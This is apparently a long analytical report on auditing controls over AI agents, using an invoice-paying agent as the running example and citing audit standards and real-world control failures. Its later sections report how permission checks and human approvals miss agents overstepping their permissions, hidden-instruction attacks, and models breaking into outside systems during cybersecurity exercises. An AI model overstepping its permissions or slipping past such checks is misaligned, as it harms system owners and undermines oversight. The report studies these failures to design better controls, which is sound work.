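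A single walkthrough can also be less representative for an agent than for ordinary software. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) includes a question for managers about whether actions follow a programmed sequence or an agent chooses the path. If the agent chooses, the next invoice may take a route that bypasses the second check. The auditor therefore needs to know whether every route to the bank passes through that check. Every route would pass through a limit built into the software that sends payments. An instruction in the agent's prompt to consult the check wouldn't guarantee this, because the agent might ignore it.

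### Weak and strong evidence

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the engineer responsible for the second check whether it covers every invoice. The engineer may not know about the timeouts, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence.
- Observation: the auditor watches the check process a batch of invoices. This shows that it worked at that time.
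- Inspection: the auditor reads the check's settings and its log for the month. This can cover the whole period, but a log entry shows only that the check ran and what verdict it gave.
- Re-performance: the auditor carries out the check again by comparing invoices with their orders, and sees whether the results agree with the check's verdicts.

Re-performance can be difficult when the control is a generative model. Accountancy Europe (2024), which represents European accountants, wrote in response to a CAQ publication that auditors may not be able to re-perform such procedures. It said human intervention and testing of the results seemed the most practical approach, which would be an argument for output tests. But an auditor can compare an invoice with an order by hand without reproducing the model's reasoning, or give the model a known error and check whether it flags the error.

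### How many cases to test

To test whether the control operated as prescribed, the auditor estimates its deviation rate. The auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would still justify the planned reliance on the control. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants to rely heavily on a control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more when the auditor relies on it less or has other evidence.

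In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 cases may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. The calculation is the same as for a clean sample of outputs, and it gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.9%. Two or more deviations would not support that conclusion. The PCAOB does not say what to do about exactly one. A control with a 5% deviation rate would produce at most one deviation in 60 cases about 19% of the time. Auditors who put a number on this risk might accept 5% to 10%, so one deviation is also too many by that standard.

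The invoice agent's second check skips 5% of invoices, so a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one skipped invoice. The same sample has only a 3% chance of including a wrong payment, because wrong payments are much rarer than skipped invoices.

Audit firms often use samples smaller than 60. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) is a survey of the Big Four and two other international firms. Of the five that gave figures, four used 90% or 95% confidence, and the other used 60% to 90%. Their tolerable rates ranged from 5% to 10%, and they typically planned for no deviations. By the paper's calculations, these policies would lead to samples of 22 to 59 cases. A sample of 22 would include at least one of the invoice agent's skips only 68% of the time. A sample that small is consistent with a tolerable rate of 10%, but at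 that rate the agent would skip the check on 10,000 invoices a month, and about 20 of the errors the check exists to catch would go through instead of 10.

The firms also disagreed about what to do when they find a deviation. Two allow auditors to double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appear. Another said it more commonly changes its planned output tests, because a larger sample is likely to contain further deviations. Allowing an auditor to double a sample of 22 after a single deviation raises the risk of accepting a control that fails 10% of the time from about 10% to about 12%.

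The auditor should sample from the whole period. If the second check worked perfectly except for 36 hours when an engineer switched it off, its deviation rate for a 30-day month would also be about 5%, but a sample taken outside those hours would include no skips. Under the PCAOB's rule, when records are missing and the auditor has no other way to test a selected case, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a deviation. This would usually apply to an agent's payment that has no trace.

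If a control logs every run, the auditor may not need to sample. As long as the log is complete, a program can match all 100,000 payments against the second check's log and list the 5,000 that had no second check. The auditor can then see whether those invoices are more error-prone than the rest. If they are, skipping the check may let through far more than 10 wrong payments.

### Testing a control with known errors

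Even a complete log would not reveal the 19 errors that the second check missed when it ran, because the log entries for those invoices look the same as the entries for correct ones. Re-performing the check on a random sample would be unlikely to find them either, since a sample of 60 payments has only about a 1% chance of including any of the 19.

A seeded error test avoids this problem because the auditor supplies the errors. For example, the auditor raises the amount on one invoice, submits another twice and changes the quantity on a third, then counts how many of these errors the check catches. The second check misses 10% of the errors it exists to catch, so the chance that 50 seeded errors reveal at least one miss is

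1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%.

An auditor testing outputs would have to check 6,100 random payments for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses extra test runs designed to fill gaps in agents' operational logs.

Measuring the miss rate takes more seeded errors than showing that the check misses some. If the check misses five of the 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 3% to 22%. For the invoice agent, that would mean between 6 and 41 missed errors a month. The auditor would need about 380 seeded errors to estimate the rate to within three percentage points.

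The auditor also has to decide where to put the errors. Cuneo and colleagues want tests to use the actual path through the company's systems. If the auditor feeds errors straight into the second check, the test measures only how often that check misses an error when it runs, which is 10%. If the auditor submits them as ordinary invoices and blocks the payments just before they reach the bank, the test also includes the 5% that get through because of timeouts. The combined failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%, which matches the 29 of 200 targeted errors that get through in an ordinary month.

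The results apply only to the kinds of error the auditor seeds. Suppose the check misses only duplicate invoices with slightly altered numbers. An auditor who seeds only wrong amounts would find no misses, so the auditor should seed several kinds of error and report the catch rate for each. The auditor could also submit an invoice with a fraudster's bank details, and the payment would go through, but an auditor who thought to do this would already know to look for a control over bank details.

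### Permissions and spending limits

A control with fixed rules is consistent, so a few well-chosen cases can show how it treats many others. To test the $10,000 limit, the auditor might propose payments of $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001, and one in a foreign currency. Two payments of $6,000 to the same supplier would test whether the agent can avoid the limit by splitting a payment. To test the agent's permissions, the auditor could try to edit a purchase order with the agent's credentials.

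The auditor needs to know which credentials those are. *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the accounting firm BDO, advises auditors to check whether a company's regular reviews of user access also cover its agents. An agent may work inside the accounting software, operate its screens from outside, or connect through a programming interface. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. If the invoice agent shares an account with other software, the log may not show which one changed an order.

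Once auditors have tested a fully automated rule, they may be able to rely on that test in later years, a practice the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The reasoning is that automated rules are not subject to human lapses such as fatigue or a forgotten step. Auditors still have to verify that the rule has not changed since the last test. They also have to keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and find them effective. If those controls were weak, someone could have altered the rule and restored it before the auditors returned.

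An unchanged program can still behave differently if someone changes the data it depends on. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. Similarly, the invoice agent's limit might come from a settings file that an engineer can edit without touching the code. New kinds of transaction can also make an old rule ineffective. A control that assumes every amount is positive stops working once credits appear in the account. Auditors therefore need to retest even unchanged rules after a while.

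### Checks that use a model

Benchmarking does not work well for a model-based check because the check may give different answers to the same question. The model judge of the MCP-Atlas benchmark did so on 72 of 500 tasks. One correct verdict is therefore weak evidence about the next, even on the same invoice.

Repeated runs can help the auditor tell whether a check with a 10% miss rate misses errors at random or always misses the same ones. Suppose the second check is a model with a 90% chance of catching any given error each time it runs. If the auditor runs it twice on each seeded error, the two verdicts will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The company could then reduce the miss rate from 10% to 1% by running the check twice on every invoice and holding the payment if either run finds an error. But if the check always catches the same 90% of errors and always misses the rest, the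 verdicts will never differ and a second run will catch nothing more.

Establishing that a model has not changed is also harder. The PCAOB considers benchmarking best suited to stable programs whose change dates the auditor can verify. It says the method can be especially effective for purchased software when the vendor does not let customers modify the code. With a model that the provider hosts, this arrangement puts the auditor at a disadvantage, because only the provider can modify the model and the company's own change records might not show that it did.

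The company can control this risk if the provider lets it stay on a fixed model version. COSO advises companies to manage models, prompts and their settings under the same change controls as other software, and to keep enough information for an audit, including the model version, parameters, prompts and outputs. Without these details, an auditor who reruns the check may be testing a different control from the one that operated during the period. Even with them, the check's verdicts may vary between runs, so the auditor can establish only how often it catches errors.

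The company therefore has to set an acceptable catch rate in advance. A model that runs on every invoice and misses 10% of errors has no deviations in the usual sense. Without an agreed threshold, an auditor cannot say whether five misses in 50 is a failure. COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change for such systems, from a single pass or fail to acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other qualities.

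How much evidence the auditor needs also depends on how people use the AI's output. If managers approve a match between an invoice and an order using only the AI's output, COSO calls this reliance on AI and expects the same standard of evidence as for other controls over financial reporting. If the AI only suggests matches and an employee repeats the work for all or a sample of them, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

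The second check may also share the agent's weaknesses. KPMG points out that when agents use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them. If the invoice agent misreads a smudged total, a check that runs on the same model may misread it too. COSO lists comparison across independent models as one way to validate AI output. An auditor can look for shared errors by including invoices in the test that the agent has misread before. For the most serious risks, Cuneo and colleagues recommend enforcing prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible, because a guardrail may not catch everything. A fixed block on payments to unapproved accounts would still work if hidden text in an invoice got past the model that screens for it.

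When another company operates the check, the auditor may have to use a report by that company's auditor. If the report covers only the description and design of the controls, the PCAOB does not accept it as evidence that they operated effectively. KPMG says that standard reports of this kind may not address every risk from agents, and that AI certifications generally do not directly address the risks in a company's financial processes.

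### Human approvals

When a control relies on human approval, the auditor has to test the approver's authority and competence as well as the process. The FRC, writing about auditors' own use of agents, says a person may decide poorly because they don't understand the task, lack technical knowledge, or trust the machine too readily (automation bias).

A sign-off alone is weak evidence of how well a manager reviewed a payment, so the auditor should look for other signs of a review. These include whether the manager saw the invoice and the order or only the agent's summary, whether the manager ever rejected a payment or asked a question, and how quickly the manager approved payments. A manager who approved 200 payments in ten minutes had an average of three seconds for each. The auditor can then re-perform some approvals, using the information the manager had at the time, and compare the decisions.

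People differ, so the sample should cover every approver. If four managers handle the same number of payments and one approves everything without looking, a random sample of 60 will contain about 15 of that manager's approvals. Auditors may miss the pattern unless they group the results by manager.

The auditor can also test people with seeded errors, by adding wrong payments to a manager's queue with the company's agreement and a block that stops the money from leaving. Managers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, so it should come without warning. The PCAOB already lists unannounced procedures among the ways to make audits less predictable. The auditor should spread the errors over the period, because a manager who catches most of them in a quiet week may miss more at the end of the month.

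### When to test again

If a control changes significantly after an auditor has tested it, the PCAOB expects the auditor to obtain evidence about the new version. For generative AI, COSO wants companies to reassess the risks before changes, including a vendor's, affect operations. It lists changes to the model, its training data, prompts, safety filters, sources of information and connections to other systems. IT leaders give similar advice about model changes in Murphy's *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (2026).

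In one of COSO's examples, a company that changes the confidence level at which its agent posts entries automatically needs approval from several people and then samples the results. In another, a vendor's update makes a system worse at reading scanned contracts. The company's quarterly monitoring detects the problem, and staff restore the old version within 24 hours, but the fault could have been in place for up to three months before it was detected.

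A control can also become less effective when nobody has changed it. In a third example, a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, and a model that estimates expenses from past invoices fails to record the monthly cost. New suppliers, invoice layouts, currencies and types of fraud could similarly make the invoice agent's controls less effective. A human approval might become less effective when a new manager takes over or the queue grows much longer. A control should therefore also be retested when the work changes, when measured accuracy falls, or when enough time has passed since the last test.

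Frequent changes make a single annual sample less informative. *From Sample-Based Testing to Continuous Assurance*, published by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, argues that yearly walkthroughs and samples of 25 no longer suit systems whose code changes several times a day. Suppose the second check uses four versions of a model in one year, each for three months. A sample of 60 from the year would contain about 15 cases from each version. If those 15 contain no deviations, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the version's deviation rate was below 18%. To show with the same confidence that each version's rate was below 5%, the auditor would need about 60 cases from each, or 240 in all.

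Seeded errors are easier to repeat because a computer can run the same set after every update. Suppose the company investigates whenever the second check misses at least 10 of 50 seeded errors. If the check's true miss rate is still 10%, it will miss that many by chance about 2% of the time. If an update has raised the miss rate to 30%, the test will detect the change 96% of the time. But if the rate has doubled to 20%, which would mean 38 missed errors a month instead of 19, the test will detect the change only 56% of the time. A larger set would improve those odds. The company should also replace some errors regularly, because engineers who see the same 50 after every update may end up adjusting the check to catch those and little else.

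## How often audits of controls have missed real failures outside AI

Auditors have tested controls over company accounts, medical devices and food for decades. Researchers have mostly studied how well those tests work by starting from a known failure and checking whether an earlier audit gave any warning. Their findings are good evidence that audits of controls miss serious problems, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

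### Companies that had to correct their accounts

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies and their auditors to report whether controls over financial reporting are effective. They must disclose any material weakness, the most serious kind of control problem. A company that later finds a serious error in its published accounts restates them, meaning it publishes corrected figures. Researchers can then look up what the company had reported about its controls while the accounts were wrong.

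Rice, Weber and Wu studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises the results. Only 134 of the companies had reported a material weakness in their controls beforehand. Another 314 acknowledged one when they restated. The remaining 211 never did, and some of them may have had adequate controls and made a mistake anyway. If all 211 had adequate controls, 30% of the companies with inadequate controls (134 of 448) gave advance warning. If none did, the figure is 20% (134 of 659).

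An earlier study, *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012), found a similar result among companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors that could be linked to a control weakness. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness while their accounts were wrong, and this share declined over time. The rest had reported that their controls were effective.

Even when auditors reported a weakness, it was often in a different part of the accounts from the error. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, compared reported weaknesses with errors at a group of companies that had restated their accounts. Auditors had reported a weakness in the same area and year as the error in only about 4% of cases. They reported one a year later in 15% to 23% of cases, two years later in 9% and three years later in 6.5%. Calvin describes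 the remaining two-thirds or so as delays of more than three years, but that group would also include weaknesses that nobody found.

### Failure to find a weakness and failure to report it

A clean report on weak controls can mean that the auditor missed the weakness or that someone preferred not to disclose it. Calvin favours the first explanation. Auditors work to a filing deadline with limited staff, and the standards let them decide whether to extend their tests after finding a first weakness. Many seem to leave the extra work until the next year's audit. In a sample of 8,648 company-years, auditors were more likely to report new weaknesses if the company had a weakness the year before. Those new weaknesses were associated with errors in the earlier year's accounts, which suggests that the weaknesses already existed then.

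Rice and Weber found signs that some weaknesses go unreported because nobody looked hard enough, and others because the company or its auditor had more to lose from bad news. Companies were more likely to report an existing weakness when their auditors had put in more effort. They were less likely to report one when they needed to raise money from outside or paid their auditors more for other services.

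The later study found another reason for companies not to disclose weaknesses in their controls. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had disclosed a weakness in advance were 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action and 15% to 26% more likely to replace their top managers. Rice, Weber and Wu think this is because managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. The comparison adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement, but companies that disclosed early may have differed in other ways.

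### What a sample of failures can't show

The studies cover only companies that had to restate their accounts. They leave out companies that reported a weakness and never restated, so they cannot show how many false alarms control tests raise. They also cannot show how often a clean report is wrong, because that depends on how many clean reports companies issued in the period. The 525 failures would be less than 3% of 20,000 clean reports, but more than 10% of 5,000.

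The studies also cannot show that control tests are worse than output tests. Auditors had tested the accounts as well as the controls, and in all 659 cases the wrong figures were still published. But the sample is biased against output tests too, because it leaves out errors they caught in time, which companies correct before publication and so never have to restate.

### How often inspectors fault each kind of test

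PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits and flag those in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors flagged an estimated 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

The PCAOB published its latest results for the four largest firms in 2026, in *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP*, *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* and *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP*. The table sorts the flagged audits by the kind of work the inspectors criticised. It counts a failure to notice an error in the accounts as a fault in output testing.

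| Firm | Audits reviewed | Audits flagged | Fault in control testing | Fault in output testing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| EY | 64 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 256 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 11 |

Inspectors faulted control testing in 7% of the 227 audits that included an opinion on controls, and output testing in 6% of all 256 audits. There were too few cases for that difference to be meaningful. Auditors do not seem to be much better at one kind of test than at the other.

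The two faults also tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, we would expect about one audit in the table to have both, but 11 did. One reason is that a mistake in testing controls can cause mistakes elsewhere in the audit. In one of these audits, Deloitte tested no control over the prices a company used to record some of its revenue. It relied on controls anyway when it chose a sample of sales, and the PCAOB found that this made the sample too small. In another, PwC tested no control over how a company classified its convertible debt and also failed to notice that the classification was wrong. The company later restated its accounts and reported a material weakness.

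In nine of the 16 audits with faulty control testing, the firm had not tested any control over a particular risk. In seven, it had tested a manager's review without evaluating what the manager did. In a simpler case from the KPMG audits, a bank's staff were supposed to check the risk ratings of loans in certain lending units but had not finished. The auditors did not take this into account when they tested the control.

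These rates do not measure how often accounts or controls were wrong. The PCAOB cautions that the accounts in a flagged audit do not necessarily contain a material error, and that the audits it inspects are not a representative sample. Inspectors chose 192 of the 256 audits because they looked risky, and 19 of the 20 flagged audits were in that group. They chose another 48 at random and flagged at most one.

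The 2025 results may also be too favourable. The four firms' combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. The fall in reported failures is therefore hard to interpret, as are similar falls in companies' own reports on their controls.

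### Certified implants and highly rated food plants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved PIP's quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

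TÜV has said that PIP deceived it, and PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. But either of two output tests might have exposed the deception. A laboratory could have analysed the gel in a few implants, ideally bought from a hospital so that PIP could not choose them. An auditor could also have compared purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants sold. The claimant argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the problem. The court held that certification bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, during which auditors must test a sample of devices.

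Food auditors have made similar mistakes, several of which are discussed in *Audits and Inspections Are Never Enough* (Powell et al., 2013). In 2008, an auditor rated a plant of the Peanut Corporation of America "superior". Salmonella in the company's products then made at least 714 people ill, and nine died. In July 2011, an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100. The first illnesses in a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people began about a week later. The auditor had recorded that the farm washed its melons without a disinfectant, but this flaw in the design of its controls had little effect on the score.

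The peanut case also shows that output tests do not help if the company can ignore them. The company's own tests detected salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, and it sold the products anyway. It had paid for the audit that rated it "superior". Nestlé sent its own auditors to two of the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and decided not to buy from it.

Like the restatement studies, these cases start from a disaster. Auditors visit thousands of food plants a year, and nobody hears about the ones that score well and have no outbreak. The cases show that a plant can score well and still make a dangerous product, but they don't show how often this happens.

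### Why hospitals measure the process of care

The best argument for testing controls comes from research on hospitals. A process measure records whether staff gave the right treatment, much as a test of controls records whether a safeguard ran, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. In *Process Versus Outcome Indicators in the Assessment of Quality of Health Care*, Mant (2001) argues that process measures are more sensitive to differences in quality. Mant and Hicks compared the two kinds of measure for heart attack care in a 1995 study and found that hospitals would need far more patients to detect a difference in deaths than a difference in treatment.

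Suppose, for example, that a drug reduces deaths after a heart attack from 10% to 7.5%. One hospital gives it to 90% of eligible patients, and an otherwise identical hospital gives it to 60%.

- The treatment rates differ by 30 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 30 patients from each hospital.
- The death rates are 7.75% and 8.5%, a difference of only 0.75 points. To have the same chance of detecting this, researchers need about 21,000 patients from each.

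Most hospitals would take decades to treat that many heart attacks. Deaths also depend on how old and ill the patients were, so researchers have to adjust for those differences. A process measure can instead exclude patients who should not receive the drug.

The comparison works only because trials have already shown that the drug saves lives. Without that evidence, we could tell from the 30 patients that the hospitals differ, but not that the difference matters. Mant also points out that outcomes reflect everything a hospital does, including hard-to-measure things such as a surgeon's skill.

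Later research suggests that the unmeasured part is large. Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction*, studied 962 American hospitals and found that standard process measures together explained only 6% of the variation between hospitals in deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. The treatments could still have been effective, because hospitals can differ little in how often they give a treatment and a lot in other ways. But a patient would have learned little from a hospital's process scores about the chance of survival there.

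### Why food safety relies on process control

Food producers have a similar problem with rare events. If one package in 1,000 contains salmonella, a test of 60 packages has a 6% chance of including a contaminated one, and the test destroys the packages. A dairy can instead heat all its milk to 72°C for 15 seconds and record the temperature continuously. Scientists know how many bacteria this kills, so the temperature record is better evidence of safety than clean test results from a few cartons.

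This reasoning led to hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), in which producers identify each hazard, choose the steps that control it and monitor those steps. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, recommends HACCP over relying mainly on tests of the finished product. Regulators still use some output tests. When the US government required HACCP in meat and poultry plants in 1996, it also introduced salmonella testing to check whether the plants' controls were working.

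### What carries over to AI agents

The sample-size argument applies to the invoice agent, whose second check skips 5% of invoices while only 0.049% of payments are wrong. But as with the heart drug, the auditor has to know how much the control helps. Hospitals needed large trials to find this out. For an agent, a seeded error test can measure it much faster, at least for the kinds of error the test includes.

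The comparison with pasteurisation works well for fixed rules, such as a payment limit, but less well for a model that reviews invoices, because the model has no equivalent of a temperature known to kill bacteria.

The outputs of many agents are also easier to test than food. An auditor can check a payment without destroying it, and a program can check every payment. The case for relying mainly on controls is therefore weaker for an agent that pays invoices than for a dairy. It is stronger for an agent whose mistakes are hard to recognise or impossible to reverse, such as one that deletes records.

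Auditors of AI agents would face almost the same pressures. A company that sells or uses an agent may choose and pay its auditor, know when the audit will take place and have reasons not to disclose a weakness. It could run a more careful model during the audit, much as PIP prepared for announced visits. Unannounced tests would make this harder.

Calvin's delays could do more damage with agents. Company auditors often get another chance to find a weakness in the next year's audit, when much of the accounting system is still the same. An agent may have changed models several times by then. If the second check had stopped working and nobody had noticed for a year, the invoice agent would have made 12 × 220 = 2,640 wrong payments instead of 588. But a company that monitors the check's log can discover that the check has stopped without waiting for an annual audit.

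## How often controls on AI agents run and still fail

A check that runs every time but still lets errors through is harder to notice than one that has stopped running. Developers and researchers have only recently begun to measure how often such checks fail, and most of their figures come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for agents that pay invoices.

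### Human approvals

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. Likewise, only 220 of the invoice agent's 100,000 payments are wrong before any control, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.78% of them.

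Anthropic ran what an auditor would call a seeded error test to find out how many bad requests people catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. If managers replaced the invoice agent's second check and caught errors at the same overall rate, they would catch about 27 of the 200 targeted errors a month instead of 171.

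Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human reviewers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so using both controls would still have let 110 through.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automatic check the default.

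Its data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because users chose between human approval and the automatic check and may have used them for different kinds of task. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

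Most other kinds of approval have no published catch rate. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways engineers may rely too much on software-testing agents, such as trusting a summary without looking for skipped tests. Enoiu proposes measuring how often engineers accept incorrect claims, but has no data yet.

### Model-based checks on actions

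Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, is a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to allow each action. It does not see the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms on ordinary commands from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from about 7% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

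With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample doesn't include dangerous actions nobody noticed. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code on 128 requests that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. According to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the product allowed 115 of 142 risky actions. The published rates imply that the model that reviews actions examined and allowed 64 of those 115, and that the other 51 never reached it, partly because Claude Code lets the agent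 edit project files without a check. An auditor who tested only the model would have missed those 51.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They used the benchmark's reference answers to decide which actions were outside the user's permission.

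| Source | Check | Actions in the test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first article | Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary commands | 17% | 0.4% |
| Same | Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Code | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | – |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | Claude Code | 253 actions under unclear requests | 81% | 20% |
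| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Code | 76 actions under unclear requests | 54% | 37% |
| Same | Codex | 200 actions under unclear requests | 93% | 10% |
| Same | Qwen Code | 84 actions under unclear requests | 80% | 31% |

On the unclear requests, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between how often the checks blocked forbidden actions and how often they blocked permitted ones. The main reason was that the checks lacked the relevant rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit.

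When the researchers added a sentence with the missing rules, misses on the same actions fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to 20–26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. False alarms fell to 2% or 3%. The agents also behaved better, and none proposed a forbidden action in 384 new runs. These results come from one benchmark that is ambiguous by design, and the added rules came from its answer key, so ordinary users would probably see lower miss rates and a smaller improvement.

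Most of these misses are therefore design failures. The invoice agent's second check could likewise run on every payment and still allow one above the contract price if it never reads the contract. An auditor who plants errors to test a control should record which rule each error breaks and check whether the control includes that rule. Otherwise, the company may pay for a better model to fix a miss caused by an unwritten policy.

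Switching to a stronger model from the same developer made little difference in the study. Codex missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer all 197 times that an action reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The miss rate alone would overstate the improvement, because false alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

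Some errors remained even when the check had the right rule and applied it. Codex rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the added rules, it gave 30 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. The fault was in how the product combined the ratings, so an auditor who examined only the authorisation ratings would have missed it.

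Clean results can also be weak evidence that a control works. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. In the same test, Codex's check evidently helped protect an OpenAI model, but 5.8% of attacks still succeeded with it, compared with 19% without it.

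### Permissions that people loosen or never set

Fixed rules fail mainly when someone sets them too loosely or leaves them out. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. It reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether.

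If the users' employers required approvals, all of those sessions would be deviations, and the deviation rate would be five times that of the invoice agent's second check. Some users may have good reasons for bypassing the checks, such as working in an isolated environment. Anthropic did not publish how often loose rules led to harm.

Other rules exist only as instructions to the agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the security rules developers had written for Claude Code could be enforced by a built-in control. A model matched 16.6% of the rules to such a control, but only about 35% of its matches proved correct when two people labelled a sample of 180 items, so the real share is probably much lower. For example, a permission setting can block a named file or command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect what a file contains. These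 figures don't measure how often agents break the rules.

### Cybersecurity tests with an open internet connection

Isolation is another fixed control. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

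A simple test of controls before the exercise, such as trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment, would have exposed the fault. Asking staff or reading the prompt would have given the wrong answer. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding led to the open connection, and staff who shared that misunderstanding would have told an auditor that the connection was closed.

Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. An auditor testing outputs by sampling those runs at random would have needed about 55,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. These figures measure how often a model broke into something when it may have had a connection, not how often isolation fails. No published figure seems to exist for how often developers connect a test environment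 to the internet by mistake.

Even the full review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident among them in August. It then scanned about 481 million traces, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests, because none of them included an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

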